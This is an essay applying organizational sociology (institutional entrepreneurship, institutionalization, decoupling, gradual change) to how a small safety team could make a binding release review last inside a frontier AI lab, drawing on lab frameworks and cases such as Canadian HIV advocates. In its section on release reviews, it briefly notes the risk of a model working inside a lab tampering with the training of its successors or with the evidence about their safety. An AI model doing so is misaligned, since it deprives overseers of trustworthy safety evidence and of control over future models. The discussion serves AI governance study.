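# Institutional entrepreneurship and AI safety teams: when a small group can make a safety practice last inside a frontier lab

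## Safety teams, release reviews and the theory of institutions

Institutional entrepreneurship is a theory in organizational sociology about how people inside an established order introduce new practices and make them last. It grew out of research on organizations such as schools, city governments and firms. The same problem arises at frontier labs such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A few determined employees can often get a lab to try a new safety check, but getting the lab to keep it after they leave is a separate task.

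Many of these employees work in a safety team, a group that finds and reduces risks from the lab's models and does not own a product. Its members design tests for dangerous abilities, run them on new models and report the results to whoever decides on release. In a statement for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI announced one such team, called Preparedness, to do the research and monitoring behind its plans for catastrophic risk. By August 2026, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, and OpenAI had replied that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whether the team survives matters less for safety than whether someone still runs the tests and whether a bad result can still delay a launch.

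### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from November 2026, sets out safeguards for three stages of a model's development and release. During research, staff keep the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. When employees start using it in their work, the company tests its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitors it closely. When outside customers get access, the company adds protections against misuse at scale.

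A release review is a required check of a model's risks before the lab releases it or uses it widely inside, and it ends in a decision by a named person or body. The definition includes internal use because a model working inside a lab might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists such tampering among the dangers it covers, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the review before internal deployment. OpenAI has proposed starting even earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that labs should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and describes full "safety cases" of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power as something to build towards.

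The review begins with capability tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. OpenAI has set three tiers of capability for each of these except manipulation, where its approach is still at an early stage. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the second tier if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches the third if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without a human.

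Testers first run a suite of automated evaluations, which are easy to repeat but measure the real danger only indirectly. A weak result can help rule out that the model has reached a new tier. If the result is strong, the company looks to slower evidence, because the automated evaluations can't prove that the model has reached the tier. This evidence includes attempts by specialists to get harmful help from the model and tests by outside organizations. OpenAI treats the capabilities found in a single round of testing as a lower bound, because users may later find better tools and prompts. The conclusion is a "holistic judgment" of all this evidence, so it depends a good deal on who makes it.

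If the model is dangerous enough, the lab needs safeguards. Anthropic described four layers in its plans of October 2024:

- controls on who gets access, and to what
- classifiers, which are models that screen requests and answers as they happen
- slower monitoring that examines the answers in more depth
- a procedure for spotting and patching jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its protections

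The lab then publishes its reasoning. A new model usually comes with a system card that describes the model's tests and safeguards. Every three to six months, Anthropic also issues a Risk Report on its public models and some internal ones, in which it has to explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk.

OpenAI's unreleased model Astra is a hard case of this sequence. On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its *Preparedness Framework*. This is OpenAI's main safety framework, meaning a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the lower "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model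 that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the finding. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received that designation. The safeguards included new monitoring, which added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The test result therefore changed what the company had to do, but OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time, and the next model to reach the threshold may face different rules.

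### Who can say no

At OpenAI, a cross-functional group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The group can only advise. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the risk. Employees can report breaches anonymously,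 and about once a year an outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

A chief executive can also stop a release without waiting for a review procedure. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) presents the company's steps as voluntary. The pause is a stronger restriction than most review procedures ever impose, but it is one leader's decision, and a successor could decide otherwise.

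Written rules are more durable than that, though perhaps less than they look. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Most of the revisions were modest, but version 3.0, in February 2026, was a full rewrite. The company had previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what rivals did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that pausing alone could leave the least careful developers setting the pace. Even if that argument is convincing, an employee who had built a review around the old commitment would have had to start again.

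### Why sociologists asked how practices persist

Here, an institution is a practice or rule that people follow as a matter of course and that does not depend on any particular person to keep it going. For example, people put out their cigarettes when they see a No Smoking sign, without asking who hung it. The example comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which uses the word institutionalization for the process by which practices and obligations take on "a rulelike status in social thought and action".

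They were trying to explain why every organization had so much formal structure if it did so little for the work. The standard theory held that organizations have departments, procedures and written policies because these are the most effective way to coordinate complicated work. But field research kept finding that staff broke rules and did not carry out decisions, and that inspections were too vague to coordinate anything.

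Meyer and Rowan's answer was legitimacy, which an organization has when others see it as proper and don't question its purpose. A patient who sees a licence on a doctor's wall rarely asks for evidence that the doctor's patients recover. Organizations get the same benefit from structures that society already regards as sensible. Once psychologists had a theory of personnel selection and a way to certify people in it, personnel departments appeared in many kinds of existing organizations. Having such a department helped an organization survive, whether or not the department hired better people. The result was often decoupling, a gap between the official structure and the daily work.

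Labs have reported small gaps of this sort themselves. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy, it found that its latest tests had finished three days after a three-month deadline, and that some had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. The company judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval to six months. Three days is a trivial delay, and Anthropic disclosed the lapse voluntarily, but a published schedule is still weak evidence of what testers did.

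Accepted structures come mostly from an organizational field, meaning the organizations that deal with and watch one another in an area of activity. A secondary school's field includes nearby schools, the education ministry, the examination board and the teachers' unions. A lab's field includes its competitors, funders and regulators, and the professions its staff belong to. In *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that fields make their members alike through three processes. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others on whom an organization depends. Mimetic pressure leads organizations to copy others when nobody knows what works. Normative pressure comes from professions with common training. As a result, they argued, sensible people who try to change their organizations paradoxically make them more similar.

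The best-known evidence is Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker's study of American cities that adopted civil service reform between 1880 and 1935, which Scott (1987) summarizes in *The Adolescence of Institutional Theory*. In the early years, a city's characteristics, such as its size and its share of foreign-born residents, predicted whether it would adopt reform. Later they didn't, and cities of every kind adopted it. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that reform had become what a proper city did. The pattern fits that conclusion but can't show city officials' motives, and legal requirements also helped reform spread. In *The Typical Tools for the Job*, Schneiberg and Clemens similarly complain that researchers in the wider literature often show that surroundings matter and then presume that culture is the reason.

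Fields also differ in their institutional logic, the shared sense of what counts as good work. In book publishing, for example, an editor may judge a year by the quality of the list while an owner judges it by sales. Wooten and Hoffman, in *Organizational Fields*, describe Patricia Thornton's study of higher education publishers. She found that publishers with certain imprint and distribution arrangements were more likely to be acquired when a market logic dominated, but that the same arrangements made no significant difference under the older editorial logic.

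This theory explains conformity much better than change. If people learn what counts as proper conduct from their field, it is hard to explain why anyone in that field would want something different, or how they would get it. Early studies tended to attribute change to outside causes, such as a new law, and treated the field as more or less static. Wooten and Hoffman date the main wave of criticism to the late 1990s, but DiMaggio had already proposed a remedy in 1988, the institutional entrepreneur. This is an actor who uses resources to create or change an institution in pursuit of an interest the actor values.

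The early theorists also disagreed about what makes a practice last. In Scott's account, Philip Selznick held that a practice becomes an institution when people value it beyond its technical use, while Zucker held that it does so when people take it for granted. A practice can be taken for granted without being valued, since an engineer may sign a form every week without caring about it. In Zucker's laboratory experiments, participants were much more likely to go along with another person, and to keep doing so, if they believed that person held a position in an organization. That gives anyone designing a review a reason to attach the practice to an office instead of a respected colleague, though the experiments did not involve commercial stakes like those of a product launch.

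### The eight-person team

Suppose that eight people at a lab form a safety team. They want the lab to test every new model for dangerous capabilities, and to release it only after an officer outside the product organization signs off. At first this happens because the team writes the tests, stays late before launches, and knows which executive to call. Within a few years, all eight have either joined a competitor or moved to other projects. Under what conditions will the tests and sign-off continue after they leave, and still be able to stop a release?

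"Still done" means done for every new model, including those that a product manager calls minor updates and those that only employees will use. "Still able to stop a release" means that the officer can refuse to sign and the refusal holds even when a team has a launch date and customers waiting. A long run of signatures doesn't show whether the officer can stop a release, because the models may all have been safe or the officer may never refuse. "After the eight have left" applies to the officer too, because if the officer is one of the eight, the lab still depends on a particular person.

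The eight are asking for more authority than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has, since leadership can reject that group's recommendations. Their proposal is closer to Anthropic's arrangement, in which a designated officer takes part in the final decision, though alongside the chief executive. The eight would have to settle with their own lab, preferably before the first refusal, whether the chief executive may overrule the officer.

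## What an institutional entrepreneur is, and whether a safety team is one

The eight people in the safety team want to move a decision about releases out of the product organization, so they may be institutional entrepreneurs in the sense Paul DiMaggio described in his 1988 essay *Interest and agency in institutional theory*. DiMaggio wrote that new institutions arise when "organized actors with sufficient resources" see them as a way to get something they "value highly". Hardy and Maguire quote this sentence at the start of their research review, *Institutional Entrepreneurship and Change in Fields*, and most later definitions build on it.

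In DiMaggio's sentence, these actors are organized, have enough resources, see an opportunity, and care a great deal about the interest at stake. All four points concern how institutions arise. People can fit the description and still fail to create an institution. The eight also need the institution to outlast their involvement, and one created by people who fit the description may not.

### DiMaggio's four premises

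Researchers have applied the term "institutional entrepreneur" to single people, companies, government agencies and social movements, so a safety team of eight with a manager, a budget and a shared task easily counts as organized. But the lab organized the team, and if its executives dissolve it, the members become eight employees in different departments, whereas members of a patients' association can keep meeting whatever any employer decides.

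The premise about resources is harder to test. Hardy and Maguire complain that researchers are often vague about what a resource is and what people do with it. In DiMaggio's account, entrepreneurs use resources to negotiate support from subordinates, allies and outside groups. The eight know how to test for dangerous capabilities, see each model early and hold the results. They don't control launch dates or anyone's pay, though they can look for allies who do. Whether the team's budget counts as its own resource depends on who pays for it.

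The word "sufficient" can also make the claim circular. If an observer decides that a team had sufficient resources only after its review has become routine, no evidence could count against DiMaggio's claim. For a fair test, the observer would have to specify the required resources in advance. For the eight, these might be enough staff to finish the tests before a normal launch date, plus one ally with the authority to hold a launch.

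Researchers disagree about when people are likely to see an opportunity for change. Many expect institutional entrepreneurs to appear in a crisis, when the old rules have weakened, or in a new field, where the rules aren't settled yet. Jens Beckert argued nearly the opposite in 1999. He thought people are more likely to break the rules when the future looks fairly certain, because they need to estimate what a planned change will bring them. Hardy and Maguire leave the question open. Both ideas seem plausible for a lab. After an alarming test result, executives may be readier to listen to the eight, but they may also find it harder to judge what they would give up by accepting a binding sign-off.

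Kamal Munir has pointed out that an event disrupts a field only if people interpret it as disruptive. If a model turns out to be far better at hacking than anyone at the lab expected, the eight can present this as proof that the lab needs an officer who can refuse a release, while a product manager can present it as proof that the existing tests work.

The last premise is that the actors value the interest highly. DiMaggio's sentence does not require the interest to be noble, and the eight probably have at least two. They want dangerous models to stay unreleased, and they want their team to keep its staff and standing. These interests are usually compatible, but they conflict when the eight have to write down their methods and train an outside officer to judge the results, because a review that any competent person can run makes its inventors easier to replace. A team that cared more about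 its standing would have a reason to keep the methods to itself. It could pass DiMaggio's test and still build a review that stops working when its members leave.

### Starting a divergent change and carrying it out

DiMaggio's definition covers many people. Julie Battilana, Bernard Leca and Eva Boxenbaum narrowed it in *How actors change institutions* (2009), where they argued that many change agents are not institutional entrepreneurs. To qualify, a change agent must start a divergent change and take an active part in carrying it out. *A Framework on Institutional Entrepreneurships* traces these two conditions to a 2006 article by Battilana.

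A divergent change breaks with the established way of dividing roles and authority. Battilana and Casciaro, in *Change Agents, Networks, and Institutions*, give the example of nurse-led discharge, in which a hospital transfers clinical tasks and decisions from physicians to nurses. Giving physicians a better discharge form would not be a divergent change, because it would only improve the existing arrangement.

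The eight are proposing one change of each kind. The new capability tests would give better information to the people who already decide on releases and leave them in charge, while the sign-off would take part of the decision away from them. A safety team could therefore run excellent tests for years, and make the lab's models safer, without any of its members being an institutional entrepreneur. Its members would qualify only once they pushed for the sign-off and helped put it into practice.

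The sign-off would diverge less at Anthropic than at OpenAI. The divergence also depends on when a lab adopts it, because Battilana and Casciaro measure divergence against the norms of an organization's institutional environment, which for a lab includes what its competitors do. If most frontier labs already gave an outside officer a veto, a lab that introduced one would be following the norm, even if its own staff had fought hard for it.

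Neither of Battilana's conditions requires success, so a failed attempt can still count as institutional entrepreneurship. But Hardy and Maguire found far fewer cases of failure than of success in the literature, so we can't use it to estimate how often institutional entrepreneurs succeed.

Several other roles in a company involve part of an institutional entrepreneur's job. An issue seller is an employee who gets senior managers to pay attention to a problem. One of the eight would be an issue seller if they wrote a memo about biological weapons and left the remedy to the executives. A product champion pushes a new product past sceptical colleagues, usually through the existing approval process, so the same people keep their authority. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing to someone with the power to act, and often loses the access needed to help fix it.

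It can be hard to tell a whistleblower from an institutional entrepreneur. Hardy and Maguire count Rachel Carson as an institutional entrepreneur because her book *Silent Spring* (1962) attacked the use of pesticides such as DDT, and Americans gave up the practice over the following decade. But Carson died in 1964. Scientists, lawyers and officials decided the outcome through arguments in a great many documents, and some of them used her arguments in ways she had never intended. She started the change, but on a strict reading of Battilana's conditions she did little to carry it out.

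Thomas Lawrence and Roy Suddaby introduced the wider term "institutional work" in 2006 for what people do to create, maintain or disrupt institutions. It covers the engineer who redesigns the launch checklist five years later and keeps the sign-off because the old version had it. She is not an institutional entrepreneur, because she did not start the practice or diverge from an existing one. But the review will not last without people like her, and a theory limited to entrepreneurs will tend to leave them out.

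### The paradox of embedded agency

Researchers call the difficulty of explaining change from inside an institution the paradox of embedded agency. Hardy and Maguire explain it by an organization's position in its field. Organizations at the centre have the power to change the field, but they benefit from the present arrangements and have trouble seeing alternatives. Those at the edge have more to gain from change and often have more ideas, because they know other ways of working, but they lack the power to make others follow.

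The eight work at a lab that is central to its field, but a team without a product is usually not central to its lab. Smets and Reihlen, in *Institutional entrepreneurship*, cite research on people in established fields who were both marginal and central, and who drew ideas from their marginal position and resources from their central one. The eight might manage that, but executives control the lab's resources, and the present arrangement works for those executives.

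Some scholars have tried to solve the paradox by looking for unusual people. Alistair Mutch studied Sir Andrew Barclay Walker, who pioneered pubs managed directly by their owners in England. Mutch concluded that Walker could depart from custom because he thought in relative isolation from other people's concerns. This may be true of Walker, but it does little to help predict who will succeed, since independence of mind is easy to find in someone who already has. Hardy and Maguire prefer explanations that start from a person's position in the field.

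Others deny that fields are as uniform as the paradox assumes. Myeong-Gu Seo and Douglas Creed argued in 2002 that institutions contradict one another, and that people caught between them begin to question both. Frontier labs have an obvious contradiction of this kind. A lab that publishes a safety framework and also promises customers a new model by spring has given its staff two accepted standards of good work, and an engineer who cites the framework to argue against the launch date is applying one of them. On this view, the eight don't need to have escaped the lab's culture, because they can appeal to a standard it already accepts.

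### The accounting firms

The large Canadian accounting firms are the hardest test of the paradox, because they had little reason to want change. In 1977, accounting firms in Alberta mainly provided accountancy and ran themselves as professional partnerships. By 1997, several described themselves as multidisciplinary practices, which offered clients a range of business services. Greenwood, Suddaby and Hinings traced this change in *Theorizing Change* (2002). In *Institutional entrepreneurship in mature fields* (2006), Greenwood and Suddaby then asked how the biggest firms, at the centre of the profession, came to introduce a new form of organization.

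They found that the firms were less bound to the accounting profession than they looked. Their global clients brought them into contact with other fields, where they saw other ways to organize. Their size and reach protected them from regulatory pressure, and because they trained their own staff, the profession had less influence over how those staff thought. Poor performance gave them a motive to change. Smets and Reihlen add that a firm can have this motive without being in real trouble, as long as it believes it is falling behind its competitors.

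The change still failed. Professional associations had endorsed the new form, but the state ended the experiment through legislation. Few institutional entrepreneurs will ever have more money, standing or professional support than these firms had, and those advantages didn't protect them from a government that could forbid the practice.

In this comparison, the accounting firms correspond to the lab, not to the eight. Like those firms, a frontier lab trains many of its own people and serves customers in many industries, so it should be able to look beyond its own field for a new kind of review. But the firms wanted a new form because they expected it to improve their business, whereas a review that can stop a launch usually threatens the lab's business in the short run. The eight therefore can't count on falling revenue to persuade the executives. If anything, a lab that feels it is losing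 ground to competitors will want fewer delays.

### The HIV/AIDS advocates

*Institutional Entrepreneurship in Emerging Fields* (Maguire, Hardy and Lawrence, 2004) describes the best-known case of change from a weak position. In the early 1990s, Canadian drug companies and people with HIV had no settled way of dealing with each other. Activists attacked companies that developed drugs without consulting them, and one company employee expected protesters to chain themselves to the doors. A few community members who had become experts on treatment began talking informally with the companies.

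In October 1995, one drug company invited community members to discuss setting up its own advisory board. Two treatment advocates, whom the study calls Roberts and Turner, helped turn this into a plan for a single national body to advise the whole industry. The community had too few volunteers to staff a board for every company, and many of them were ill. The Canadian Treatment Advocates Council opened in February 1997. By 2000, nine drug companies and the federal health department were funding it, and Maguire and colleagues concluded that no company would now consider bringing a new HIV drug to market without consulting the community.

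Roberts and Turner had little money or formal power, but people with HIV and the companies both trusted them, even though the two groups distrusted each other. People with HIV knew them as openly gay, HIV-positive volunteers who held senior posts in patients' coalitions. The companies saw them as well-informed people who would rather talk than protest.

They also bargained hard over seats. Roberts had backed a plan to allocate them by region, but by his account people at the meeting rejected the draft within half an hour. Turner wanted a seat for every province, but he knew that the coalitions in Montreal, Toronto and Vancouver would object, because most people with HIV lived in those cities. He offered each coalition its own seat if it accepted the ten provincial seats. Later the council set up a permanent team to deal with each company that funded it, and an employee at one company began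 routinely sending over draft booklets for patients.

The evidence that Roberts and Turner mattered is better than usual for this literature. Maguire and colleagues found 77 people who played some part in the change, then narrowed them to 29 who had taken on at least three of ten roles, such as drafting documents or sitting on the first board. Roberts had taken on all ten and Turner eight. Four people described themselves as instrumental, but other interviewees named only Roberts and Turner.

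The study attributes much of Roberts and Turner's success to their position, but its data suggest that position can't be the whole explanation. It scored all 29 people on nine features that gave someone legitimacy, such as being HIV-positive or holding a senior post. Roberts had all nine and Turner had eight. Two others had the same scores, yet one took on only four of the ten roles and the other only three. The right position may have been necessary, but most of the work was done by people who chose to take it on.

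Maguire and colleagues acknowledge that this is a single case, and that few diseases have produced such a political community of patients. They were also close to their subject. One had helped found an HIV/AIDS fundraising organization, and another had facilitated some of the early meetings. For the eight, the most serious limit is that the study ends in 2000, when the council was three years old and Roberts was still formally involved in it, so we can learn a lot from the case about how outsiders can start a practice but almost nothing about whether it lasts after they leave.

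### What happens to pioneers

The advocates kept the position they had won at least until 2000, while an older body, the Canadian AIDS Society, lost its leading role on treatment. Pioneers often do worse. In American radio broadcasting, fringe companies introduced new practices, which became the industry's conventions after the dominant companies adopted them. Hardy and Maguire think this pattern is typical. Central organizations adopt a new practice, often to stay dominant, and remain central. When outsiders force a change, the powerful usually make only limited concessions, which David Levy and Maureen Scully call "hegemonic accommodation".

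The eight could lose their project in this way. The lab might adopt their tests, praise them in public and quietly drop the officer's power to refuse. Or a larger competitor might copy the tests, and its version might become the standard. Either outcome would give the eight half of what they wanted, because a powerful organization would have taken over the tests and they would no longer depend on the eight. But the new owner would choose which parts to keep, and it would be most likely to drop the part that can stop a release.

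The size of the danger depends partly on whether frontier AI is more like an emerging field, such as Canadian HIV advocacy in 1995, or a mature one, such as Canadian accounting in 1977. Maguire and colleagues describe an emerging field as one without clear leaders or shared norms, where people from many positions can influence events. In a mature field, the leaders are known and the rules are settled. Frontier AI fits neither description well, because its leading labs are well known but are still rewriting their rules for reviewing models. Smets and Reihlen call fields that combine features of both "maturing", such as management consulting in Germany. In a maturing field, a small team has a real chance to shape a practice, but large organizations are already in place to take it over.

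Smets and Reihlen also give a reason to be cautious about the hopeful cases. Much of the early research studied new fields, or people on the edge of old ones, where institutions had little influence. It therefore showed more about how people build institutions where few exist than about how they change strong ones. They add that disadvantaged actors may be keener on change but are "less equipped to make it stick".

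### Heroes and their helpers

Critics of the theory complain that it credits a few heroes with what many people did. Hardy and Maguire illustrate the problem with two articles that April Wright and Raymond Zammuto published in 2013 about English county cricket between 1943 and 1962. One names Colonel Rait-Kerr more than fifty times and presents a new format for the game as his project, which others completed after his death. The other covers a longer period, never mentions him, and attributes the change to struggles between elite and marginal groups and to shifts in the wider society. The same researchers were describing the same sport, so the colonel's importance depended a good deal on how they told the story.

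Defenders of the theory can reply that an institutional entrepreneur may be a group, and that careful studies already say so. Maguire and colleagues state that Roberts and Turner did not restructure their field alone, and many later researchers have borrowed ideas from the study of social movements to describe change without a single leader. The reply is fair, but if everyone who helped counts as an institutional entrepreneur, the term no longer distinguishes anyone, and it becomes impossible to ask whether labs that have such people do better than labs that don't. Battilana's conditions can keep the category small by limiting it to people who helped start the divergent change and then worked to carry it out. Everyone else's contribution can be described as institutional work.

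The objection matters more for a safety review than for cricket. If people at a lab say the sign-off works because one brilliant evaluator won't let a bad model through, they are describing a practice that could end when that person resigns. Rait-Kerr's story is more encouraging, because other people finished the job after he died.

Hardy and Maguire also complain that researchers tend to leave out the people who resist a change, or treat them as obstacles for the entrepreneur to win over, and tend to assume that the change was an improvement. At a lab, the product manager who objects to the sign-off might be protecting a bonus. She might also have noticed that the tests raise many false alarms, or that the officer doesn't understand the product. Readers of an account written entirely from the safety team's side couldn't tell which of these explained her objection.

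### From fields to single firms

A more basic doubt is whether the theory applies here, since DiMaggio and most of his successors wrote about whole fields, such as a profession or an industry, while the eight want to change one company. In *Collective Action in Institutional Entrepreneurship*, Pimentel, Major and Cruz (2023) applied the Battilana model to divergent changes inside a government agency and noted that researchers had paid little attention to collective action at that level.

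The most important difference is hierarchy. Nobody could order Canada's drug companies and AIDS organizations to consult each other, so Roberts and Turner had to trade for every vote. Inside an organization, someone can give that order, as Alberta's provincial government did when it imposed business planning on its departments. A chief executive could likewise introduce the sign-off tomorrow. A review is therefore much easier to start in a lab than in a field, and also much easier to abolish. Unlike the eight, Roberts and Turner also turned their practice into a separate organization with its own accounts and several funders, so no single company could close it.

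The theory is still useful inside organizations, because even an executive's order has to get past people's habits. In *Toward Organizational Pluralism*, Heinze and Weber (2016) studied two programmes of integrative medicine, which combines conventional and alternative treatments, inside large healthcare organizations. They call the people behind such programmes institutional intrapreneurs. According to the paper, the older way of thinking was already built into the organizations' routines, policies and status rankings, so a newcomer met resistance even where nobody had set out to resist.

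The intrapreneurs used opportunities as they came up to create and strengthen free spaces, which are parts of an organization where people can work by different rules. They then used what they had built there to bring elements of the new approach into the rest of the organization. For the eight, a free space might be a single product team that agrees to let an outside officer decide on its next release. If the trial went well, the eight would have a working example, some trained staff and a few allies on the product side before they approached anyone else.

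Other studies of single organizations also find insiders who began a divergent change. *Dual embedded agency* looks at physicians with two kinds of training who brought integrative medicine into healthcare organizations, and suggests that belonging to two traditions let them see past either. Some of the eight may have a similar advantage if they trained in a field such as aviation safety before coming to AI. In *How Front-Line Public Managers Become Institutional Entrepreneurs*, Gullmark followed front-line healthcare managers in a large Norwegian municipality. The managers saw a need for change, made the case with stories from daily operations, and negotiated directly for the support of politicians, administrators and professionals.

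So the objection about levels doesn't rule the eight out, but it changes what they should expect. The managers in Norway could start a change from a junior position because they got support from above, and Heinze and Weber studied early efforts, before anyone could know how long the results would last. A free space in a company also depends on permission, so the executives who let the eight try out a sign-off on one model can end the trial before the next model.

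## What it means for a safety practice to stick

Whether a safety practice has stuck should be judged by something other than how long it lasts. Zucker (1987), in *Institutional Theories of Organization*, explains that earlier researchers used persistence both to define an institution and to recognize one, which made their argument circular. If an institution is simply whatever lasts, then saying that a release review became an institution doesn't explain why it lasted.

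Zucker instead uses two criteria. First, people experience an institution as a rule, a fact about how things work that they don't expect to argue with. Second, it has a place in the organization's formal structure that isn't tied to particular people or situations. The eight's sign-off would meet the first criterion if a product manager planned her launch around it as she would around a public holiday. It would meet the second if nobody could publish a model without approval from an office named in the launch checklist, whoever held that office.

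A practice can have one mark without the other. Colleagues may treat a respected evaluator's advice as binding although no document mentions it, and a checklist may include a signature that everyone regards as optional. Both marks also come in degrees. In Zucker's example, schools share a grading system, but what teachers teach and how is much less settled. People at a lab might likewise take it for granted that someone tests whether each model can help with biological weapons, but still argue every time about what result should count as dangerous.

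Researchers disagree about whether a practice that depends on punishment is institutionalized. DiMaggio and Powell count coercion among the forces that spread institutions, whereas Zucker's side sees any use of sanctions as a sign that people still find the alternatives attractive. On that view, a lab hasn't institutionalized the sign-off if it has to dock managers' bonuses to make them send models to the officer. The sign-off could still keep dangerous models away from customers, but only as long as someone is willing to keep docking bonuses.

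### From habit to routine

Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, divide the process into three stages. In the first, habitualization, an organization works out an arrangement for a recurring problem and writes it into its own procedures. Few outsiders know about the arrangement, and those with something similar do it differently. Such arrangements sometimes last only as long as one person holds the job. The eight's tests would start at this stage.

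In objectification, decision makers come to agree that the practice is worth having, and organizations adopt it partly because others already have. This stage often needs champions. Their main task is theorization, which means naming a general failing in how organizations currently work and justifying the new practice as the remedy. They also need a few cases where the practice has visibly worked. Tolbert and Zucker put quality circles and employee assistance programmes at this stage. Such practices usually outlast those at the first stage, but many are fads.

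In the last stage, sedimentation, almost every organization that is supposed to have the practice has it, and the practice has outlived a generation of members, so newcomers who never heard the original arguments treat it as given. Tolbert and Zucker's American examples are university tenure, drinks on aeroplanes and the office memo. Email has since largely replaced the memo, which fits their view that undoing a full institution usually takes a major shift in markets or technology. Such shifts are frequent in AI, so even a fully institutionalized safety practice could be undone.

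According to Tolbert and Zucker, a practice is likely to reach the last stage if few people oppose it, advocates keep promoting it, and it is clearly linked to the results people want. That link will be hard to show for a release review, because a review that has prevented a disaster looks much like one that was never needed. Tolbert and Zucker expect organizations to drop a practice whose benefits are hard to demonstrate once someone offers a newer one said to have the same benefits.

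Their model describes how practices spread between organizations. They left change inside a single organization for later work, though they thought similar processes likely occur there. At a lab, the relevant generation is the people who remember why the review began.

### Two kinds of decoupling

A review can also remain in a lab's written policy but do very little. Meyer and Rowan described decoupling as a gap between policy and practice. For example, a lab's policy might require tests on every new model, but a product team might ship a model untested by calling it an update, or cut the tests short to meet a launch date.

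In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argue that a gap between means and ends has become more common and matters more. With this kind of gap, people follow the policy, but it doesn't produce the intended result. Suppose a lab asks every model two hundred multiple-choice questions about viruses, records the score and sends it to the officer, who signs. Everyone has complied, but the review doesn't protect anyone if the score doesn't predict whether a novice could make a dangerous virus with the model's help.

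An auditor who compares a lab's records with its policy can find out that a required test was skipped, but not whether the test is any use. Anthropic's outside check of its procedures has this limit.

When an organization monitors work whose effects are hard to see, Bromley and Powell expect it to develop a more complicated internal structure, keep reforming itself, and shift resources away from its main goals. Anthropic's frequent revisions of its policy could be an example of this constant reform, or a sensible response to models that keep changing. We can't tell which from the number of revisions.

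Tolbert and Zucker argue that a structure has to generate action to be an institution, so a decoupled one doesn't qualify. They also doubt that a decoupled structure could keep its symbolic value once everyone knew it had no effect. That doubt is weaker for labs, because outsiders can rarely see how a review works from day to day. But their stricter use of the word is the right one for the eight. By that standard, a sign-off that nobody performs hasn't stuck, but one that everybody performs to no purpose has. The second case is in a way worse, because it takes up the time and trust that a better review would need.

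### How a review changes without anyone repealing it

The British House of Lords began as a gathering of landowners, and the early Labour Party wanted to abolish it. No government did. Instead, a series of reforms cut its powers and changed its membership, until it became a notable defender of civil liberties. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, use this history to show how far an institution can move without a dramatic break. They distinguish four kinds of change, and each could happen to a release review:

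- **Displacement:** new rules replace the old ones, either at once or gradually as people defect to a rival system. A lab could abolish the officer's sign-off and let each product head certify their own models.
- **Layering:** people add new rules on top of the old ones or beside them. A lab could create a fast track for small updates, and after a year most releases might use it.
- **Drift:** the rules stay the same while circumstances change, and nobody updates them. Mahoney and Thelen's example is Japan, where the ruling party kept its advantage partly by not moving parliamentary seats to the growing cities.
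- **Conversion:** the wording stays the same, but people interpret it in a new way or use it for a new purpose. A lab could turn a report meant to inform the release decision into a brochure for customers.

Drift is a particular danger when a review depends on a test score. Suppose the eight write a hundred hacking tasks, and the lab agrees that any model that solves more than sixty must go to the officer. In the first year, the lab's models solve between thirty and seventy-five, so the officer sees only the most capable ones and has time to study them. Two years later, even the cheapest model solves ninety-five. The officer now receives every model, and she can't use the test to decide which ones need the closest look. Unless the lab gives her more staff, she will spend less time on each, even though the rule hasn't changed and still looks strict on paper.

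*Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) found that scores on several familiar benchmarks were crowded near the top, so small differences between models had become hard to interpret. Harder tasks would solve the problem, but someone has to write them, and that work may well stop when the people doing it leave.

Mahoney and Thelen also predict which kind of change to expect, based on whether defenders of the existing rules can block a change and how much discretion people have in applying the rules. When discretion is wide, they expect conversion if defenders are weak and drift if defenders are strong. (When there is little discretion, they expect displacement if defenders are weak and layering if defenders are strong.) A lab whose chief executive can rewrite the policy and whose reviewers reach a "holistic judgment" fits the conditions for conversion. If the eight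 persuade the board to protect the review from repeal, the review becomes more likely to weaken through drift, so they will still need someone whose job is to keep it up to date.

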